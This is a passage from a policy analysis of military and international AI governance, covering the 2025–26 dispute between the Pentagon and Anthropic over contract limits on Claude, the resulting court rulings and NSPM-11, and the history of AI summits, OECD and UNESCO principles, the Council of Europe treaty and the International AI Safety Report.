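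The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and let the department use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

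Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, its contractors and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to obtain safety test results, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

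Amodei refused on 26 February. The government then took four measures, which had fared very differently by late November:

| Measure | Effect | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Every agency must stop using Anthropic's technology | A district court blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | They may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | The same court blocked it |
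| Risk label under a 2010 law | Anthropic may not supply national security systems | The same court set it aside |
| Risk label under a 2018 law | The department and its contractors may not use Claude in its information systems | An appeals court upheld it |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the use of the labels unprecedented and reports Anthropic's estimate that the March label cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth far less, up to $200 million over two years. A private customer could have cancelled the agreement but could not have told Anthropic's other customers to leave.

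### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One of them, a 2010 law, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

Lin thought two of the government's own actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the security case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

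Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found no technical explanation of how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic had shown, and nobody disputed, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, or see what military users typed. Its two limits were promises in a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing.

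The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot use old versions for ever. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions on AI safety.

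Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced restrictions in its contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling weakens the position of all suppliers, including those that have never argued with the Pentagon.

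On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged from the court's record that it would probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

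Meanwhile the Pentagon has largely got what it wanted. By 10 September it had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. After the appeals ruling, lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products. Even if Anthropic later wins in court, those customers may not return.

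### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot dismiss the head of a private company. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models could shut down and cause an operation to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of vital AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

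The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the dispute was over who decides how the military may use AI, and Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little in practice.

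Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he defended the limits on narrower grounds. Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of records of people's movements, and AI could turn them into individual profiles that human staff would not have time to compile. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

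The accountability argument would be very strong against a company that tried to approve or veto particular operations. Michael said Anthropic had come close to this by proposing that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court linked this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the government acted that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

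The argument is weaker against limits that a supplier states in advance. The Pentagon had worked under these two limits for more than a year, and even Lin agreed that it could choose a different company. A use can also be lawful without elected representatives having considered and approved it. Congress has not passed a general law on autonomous weapons, and the main American rule is a Pentagon directive that the defence secretary can rewrite. People who want elected governments to set the limits therefore have good reason to want Congress to legislate.

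Competition between suppliers also helped the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. Their employers had less reason to help. When several companies can do the same job, the buyer can choose the one with the fewest conditions, and a company that refuses alone loses the contract without preventing the use it objects to.

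### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

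The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The order also covers work these companies do as subcontractors. An agency may end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House.

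The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the clause as covering companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and says most observers consider it a response to the Anthropic dispute. The wording is less definite, because it refers to the "capability to prevent use", and a written promise arguably doesn't give a supplier that capability. It also doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern. A cautious company would probably drop its restrictions rather than find out how officials interpret the clause.

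The exceptions show how much the government still depends on the company it was punishing. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, and Breaking Defense notes that the memorandum allows a waiver for it.

NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and requires a review every year after that. The 2023 version allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some systems before development and again before use. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. Yearly reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this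 quickly, but they also give each secretary a regular chance to loosen the policy.

NSPM-11 does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls this lip service. The ban does not address Anthropic's worry about surveillance that is still legal. NSPM-11 also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by Biden and its associated guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI. One was removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had both endorsed keeping humans in control of those decisions. Other laws and policies still apply, so the cancellation does not by itself permit the uses on the list.

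That same month, the Commerce Department issued an order on who could use Anthropic's models abroad. This gave the federal government influence over a different part of Anthropic's business from the one the Pentagon controlled.

National rivalry is prominent in NSPM-11, which promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. This rivalry helps explain why the Pentagon wanted the best models quickly and without conditions, but it explains the punishment of Anthropic less well. Trump's announcement attacked a "radical left, woke company" and did not mention China, and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it emphasised a war under way more than a technological race, citing the danger of judges managing the military's supply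 of AI "during an active military conflict".

### International limits on military AI

Domestic AI laws often exempt armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out. Governments have tried to agree on limits for military AI in two other forums.

One is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits produce soft law, and support for it has shrunk:

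| Summit | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The Seoul text was more specific than the Hague text, a general call for responsible use, and it included human control over nuclear weapons, so China's refusal may have reflected the wording as well as the rivalry. At A Coruña, in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed anyway, even though Ukraine was fighting a war in which both sides used AI in drones.

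States have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks could lead to a binding treaty, but any country can block an agreement because decisions require consensus. In 2019 the participants agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They later gave a group of experts until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control.

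The UN General Assembly votes by majority, which makes it easier to see where countries stand. In November 2025, its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for further work towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but its vote changed with its government. It already opposed a new treaty under Biden, when American officials argued that the existing laws of war were enough. That legal disagreement would remain even if the rivalry with China eased.

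## How international AI forums were built, 2019 to 2024

Governments found it easier to agree about civilian AI than about weapons. Between 2019 and 2021 they wrote ethical principles for every kind of AI system, from credit scoring to medical diagnosis. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, they turned to the risks of the most capable models. Only one of the many texts these efforts produced was a treaty.

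### The OECD principles

The OECD's member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It grew out of the work of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. It contains five principles, covering both ethics and safety, for anyone who builds or runs AI. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and privacy, be open enough for people it harms to challenge its output, and work safely, and those responsible for it should be accountable. Five further recommendations are for governments and include funding research and preparing workers for change.

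A month later, G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. China thus accepted much of the content without joining the OECD's system for reviewing it.

The OECD recommendation is not legally binding and does not require countries to file reports. An OECD committee reports on progress after five years and regularly after that. The first review (OECD, 2024) concluded that governments were putting the principles into practice. The committee represents those same governments, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

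The OECD revised its AI principles in 2024 to address misinformation, deliberate misuse and people's ability to override or shut down a harmful system. The principles are still in use in 2026, and their clearest effect has been on the wording of laws. The OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system reappears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's treaty, and the EU's AI Act follows it closely. Shared definitions help different countries' rules work together, though they don't protect anyone by themselves.

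### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel of experts on AI, partly inspired by the UN's climate panel. The Trump administration held back at first because it feared the panel would lead to heavy regulation. It changed its mind in May 2020, partly because of rivalry with China. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, argued at the time that democracies needed to counter China's use of AI for surveillance. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started the next month with the EU and 14 countries, including the United States but not China.

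GPAI's experts studied responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercial uses. They produced reports and pilot projects, but members did not have to follow their advice or report on their own conduct. The partnership had grown to 29 members when it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, bringing membership to 44.

By 2026 GPAI was in effect an OECD programme. The OECD lists among its priorities better data on national AI policies, computing capacity and investment, along with analysis of AI agents. The merger reduced GPAI's independence somewhat, but it also stopped two bodies with overlapping members from doing similar work, so it is poor evidence that international cooperation broke down.

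### The UNESCO Recommendation

All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It covered subjects such as gender, culture and the environment in more detail than the OECD principles, and it opposed using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

A UNESCO recommendation does not bind member states as a treaty would, but they must submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done, in this case every four years. UNESCO also helps governments assess how ready they are to carry it out, and has done so for dozens of them. But it cannot punish governments that don't comply. China accepted the text and kept using AI for surveillance on a very large scale.

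The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It had left at the end of 2018, mainly over what it considered bias against Israel, and it rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. The reasons it gave, Palestinian membership and UNESCO's promotion of "divisive social and cultural causes", have little to do with AI, but the withdrawal will take the largest AI power out of the forum with the widest agreement on AI ethics.

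### The Hiroshima process

The G7's leaders discussed generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by an American advocacy group, lists the code's eleven actions, which include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, sharing information, securing models, labelling AI-generated content and investing in safety research.

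The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. After a trial with 20 organisations, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a standard set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes the OECD's warning that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. Readers can compare the companies' answers but have to trust that they are accurate.

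Seventeen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school, published reports in April 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version, with different questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or only use them. The OECD (2026) wanted to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to take part. The list at the launch included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online shop Zalando. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's leading developers were not on it. Anthropic had reported in the first round and may do so again, since companies can submit at any time. But more reports from companies that only use AI would reveal little about the dangers of frontier models.

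The day after the launch, the G7's digital ministers issued a declaration that praised the new framework and acknowledged international efforts to spread it (G7, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the G7's leaders met in Évian, France, and did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of their texts, as Tanner and colleagues point out. They had cited it at their previous summit, in Canada in 2025.

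Despite the omission, the leaders did address AI's risks. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks of frontier models, and a group of cyber experts to share more information about them. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, adds that they agreed to share data and seek impartial evaluations and common standards. Digital subjects made up a smaller share of the leaders' commitments at Évian than in 2025, when they made up 47 per cent. Bitter attributes the fall mainly to wars, economic troubles and the large number of other commitments. The omission shows that the process had lost prominence, but the ministers' support suggests that the practical work will continue.

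### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections from his own party. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks were best addressed through international cooperation. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, though the summit focused on dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

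The signatories promised to keep meeting and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. They did not limit AI development or require anyone to test a model.

The Bletchley summit was already less inclusive on its second day. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, discussed with leading companies how governments could help test models before and after release, and they endorsed a statement on the subject. Testing would have given governments access to confidential systems, so there were security reasons to keep the group small. But this meant that China, which had joined in describing the danger, had no part in the most practical proposal for dealing with it.

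South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and made innovation and inclusion equal priorities with safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their new AI safety institutes, and 16 companies made the safety commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI later found hard to keep. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a model's risks would become severe enough to need special safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight.

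China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The wording was more specific than at Bletchley, so China may have objected to the content as well as to the other signatories. Bletchley was therefore the only summit up to then at which the two leading AI powers had agreed on a statement.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's convention was legally much more ambitious. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). China was not involved. It could join after the treaty takes effect, but only if every country that has ratified it agrees.

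The AI treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024 requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency, privacy and equal treatment, assess risks, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. If a system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The treaty therefore addresses a central concern of AI ethics, since these protections would help someone whom an automated system had wrongly refused a benefit.

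It has large gaps elsewhere:

- **National security.** A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although it is still expected to respect international law and its own democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** The treaty does not cover national defence at all.
- **Research.** It does not cover systems that are still in development, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.
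- **Private companies.** Governments must apply the treaty to public bodies and their contractors. For other companies, they can choose between applying its rules and taking "other appropriate measures".

The treaty would not have covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or most of what an AI laboratory does before it releases a model. It lets each country choose how to apply the rules to private companies, a compromise with the United States, which had wanted the treaty to concentrate on public bodies. Norway has said it will apply the rules to companies directly, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, whose strictest requirements it has postponed until December 2027.

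Governments that ratify the treaty must set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years. If they disagree about what it requires, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. The treaty creates no court and no fines, and a country can leave by giving about three months' notice.

By September 2026 the treaty had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). They came from 20 countries and the EU. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that members had approved the treaty in March by 455 votes to 101. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed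 separately, but the EU's agreements bind them under EU law.

The treaty needs four more ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified it. The treaty's delay in taking effect is not unusual so far. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took more than two and a half years to take effect, and it later gained members around the world.

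### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

The American resolution, of 21 March, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would support economic and social development. It called on countries not to use AI systems that could not be operated in line with international human rights law. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it. China's resolution, of 1 July, had more than 140 co-sponsors and focused on helping poorer countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to benefit from AI. It also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, at a time when the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

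Neither resolution was binding or covered military AI. Supporting each other's text did not require the United States to change its export controls or China to change its surveillance. Still, the two governments publicly endorsed each other's priorities during a trade dispute over AI chips. In September, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which began the process of creating new UN bodies on AI.

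### How much cooperation there was to lose

The two countries' positions differed from one agreement to the next:

| Agreement | United States | China | Legal force | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Yes | Only the G20 version | None | None for countries; a committee reviews progress |
| GPAI, 2020 | Yes | No | None | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Joined in 2023, leaving in December 2026 | Yes | Not binding | Countries, every four years |
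| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Yes | No | None | Companies, if they choose |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | No | None | None |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None | None for countries |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | No | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Countries, within two years |

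No commitment in the table has ever bound both the United States and China, and no international body has penalised a government or a company for breaking one. There was therefore no system of international control to collapse when the later trouble came. China did not abandon GPAI or the Hiroshima process either, since it never belonged to them.

The forums had nonetheless been making progress. In five years, governments had gone from agreeing on general principles to questioning companies about their practices, planning joint tests and signing a treaty. The forums had also brought the United States and China together to discuss catastrophic risk. Losing such meetings is serious in itself if an AI race is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, the more serious loss would be the chance to build on them with inspections and enforceable rules.

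## How the AI summits moved away from safety after 2024

In November 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) committed governments to identifying the safety risks they shared from frontier AI, studying them scientifically and adopting policies to address them, alongside better tests and more openness from developers. The governments also promised to support an international network of researchers and to keep meeting. The summits have continued, but their subject has changed, and the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety".

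| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| **Host's aim** | Agreement on the dangers of frontier AI | Innovation, investment and AI in the public interest | Wider access to AI and its use for development |
| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, on the list published with the text |
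| **Refusals** | No major AI power | United States and Britain | No major AI power |
| **Words on severe risk** | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | None |
| **Commitments made** | Shared research on risks, safety testing, further summits | Work on public-interest AI and on AI's effects on jobs and energy | None binding; support for voluntary schemes |

The agenda widened beyond safety at the 2024 Seoul summit, but that summit also produced the most specific safety promises, so the decisive move away from safety came in Paris.

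### What France changed

France broadened the summit to cover innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. He declared, "We're in the race" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion programme for Europe and promised to cut red tape.

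Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, but the official programme had no slot for presenting them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that organisations hastily arranged sessions on the frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on extreme risks, so he had reason to be disappointed, but he also noticed that people said little about the harms AI was already causing.

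The written statement covered ethics more than the speeches did. Its signatories, including China, supported human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer rights, and called for safe and trustworthy AI. They briefly praised the safety work of the earlier summits but added nothing to it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* describes a "welcome shift" from talk of existential threats to common concerns such as inclusion and the future of work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) presents the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. This is generous, because the statement left out the dangers that the first two summits had met to discuss.

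### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence of them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. He had come to talk about opportunity, and The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and economic growth that benefits workers.

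Rivalry with China was part of the reason the summits moved away from safety. Vance warned other governments about cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states. But he also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, a commercial grievance that mostly concerned Europe.

The statement contained no warnings about severe risk, so such warnings can hardly explain why the United States refused to sign it. Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a report in the Times that American officials had insisted the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final version kept its language on sustainability. Many observers also suspected that the US government disliked the passages on diversity and inclusion. In a later speech, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, called existential risk an "ideological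 fixation" and criticised concern about social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Ideology and doubt about the risks therefore probably contributed as much to the refusal as competition with China did.

A spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. The spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. A British minister, Twycross (2025), repeated both objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

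The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI attributes Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration partly to strategic alignment with Washington. Britain's official explanation was that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. That fits its decision, three days after the summit, to put "Security" in the name of its AI institute. It fits less well with Britain's decision a year later to join the United States in signing the New Delhi text, which was no more practical about global governance and did not mention national security.

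Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a prominent critic of the neglect of safety at Paris, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks, its economic effects and "the need for democracies to keep the lead", so even he wanted more discussion of national rivalry.

### What governments signed in New Delhi

India held the first summit in the series to take place in the Global South. The five-day summit brought what Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes as a $200 billion boost for the country. Support for the New Delhi Declaration kept growing after the summit, from 88 countries and organisations in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 89 in a later official list and 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a page on an Indian government portal.

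The list of 89 in AI Impact Summit (2026) includes the United States, China, Britain and the EU, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from it.

The declaration was easy to sign. It is short and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It covers seven subjects: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social inclusion, skills, and energy efficiency. For most of them, governments "take note" of a scheme, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without endorsing it. One such scheme, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. Another, the Global AI Impact Commons, is meant to help countries copy one another's successful uses of AI.

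On security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of learning more about "potential security aspects". They do not promise to test frontier models or ask developers to disclose anything. The declaration also omits the ethical issues of human rights, privacy and bias, which the Bletchley text had mentioned.

Several leading developers made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in different languages. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili would help many people not covered by English-language tests. But unlike the Seoul promise, neither commitment restricts what a company may release.

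The text also came close to what the United States had reportedly wanted in Paris. It mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, and its environmental passage is mainly about energy efficiency. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government still rejected global governance of AI. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), from the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the coming UN talks would determine whether New Delhi's principles became enforceable standards.

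### A wider agenda or a weaker one

Critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh see this history as a retreat from safety. The Week gives a more favourable account, in which India added economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability to an agenda that had focused on frontier risks. Most governments may care more about jobs and access to AI than about the behaviour of models built by a few American and Chinese companies.

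There is good evidence for this view. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government in one of those regions could reasonably put access to AI first. China's 2024 UN resolution on access for poorer countries won wide support, and the New Delhi summit attracted three times as many countries as the Bletchley summit.

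But the hosts' wish to discuss development explains only why they added it, not why safety received less attention. The Bletchley declaration had covered catastrophic harm, bias, privacy and support for developing countries in a couple of pages, so there was room for all of them. India's own technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, treated safety and development as compatible. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, he called safety and security "critical priorities", drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and wrote that safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South.

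A likelier reason for the omissions is that India wanted a text the United States and China would both sign. The negotiations were private, so this is an inference from the result. If it is correct, India gave up most of the text's potential effect to get two important signatures.

The development argument fits France less well because France is a rich country. Its president used the summit to announce investments and declare that Europe was in the AI race. Competition explains France's choices better, although the passages on rights and work in the Paris statement show that competition was not the only influence.

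Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to put safety back at the centre of the Indian summit. He expected that combining extreme risks, faster development and social inclusion in one meeting would produce tension and watered-down results. He preferred separate channels for safety, run with technical and security experts, partly because the United States might accept a narrower agenda more readily. If those channels worked, a summit that left out safety would do little damage. Two such channels already existed, both of which came out of the early summits.

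### The International AI Safety Report

An interim version of the report was ready for Seoul, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The writers consider all the comments but make the final decisions themselves. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, organise the work.

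Governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team doesn't need that approval, so it can publish faster and no government can veto an awkward finding. But governments also don't have to accept the findings. The AI report's own panel gives only technical feedback, and the report recommends no policies.

The United States did not back the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The previous edition listed the US Commerce Department among its supporters, but the new panel has a Chinese nominee and no American one. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that American officials commented on drafts but declined to support the final version. The department did not explain why. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January, so the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international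 bodies rather than a judgement on AI safety.

The report lost little expertise as a result, since researchers at Stanford and Princeton helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its reviewers. The political loss is greater, because the government with the most influence over leading developers can now treat the report as other countries' work.

### The network of AI safety institutes

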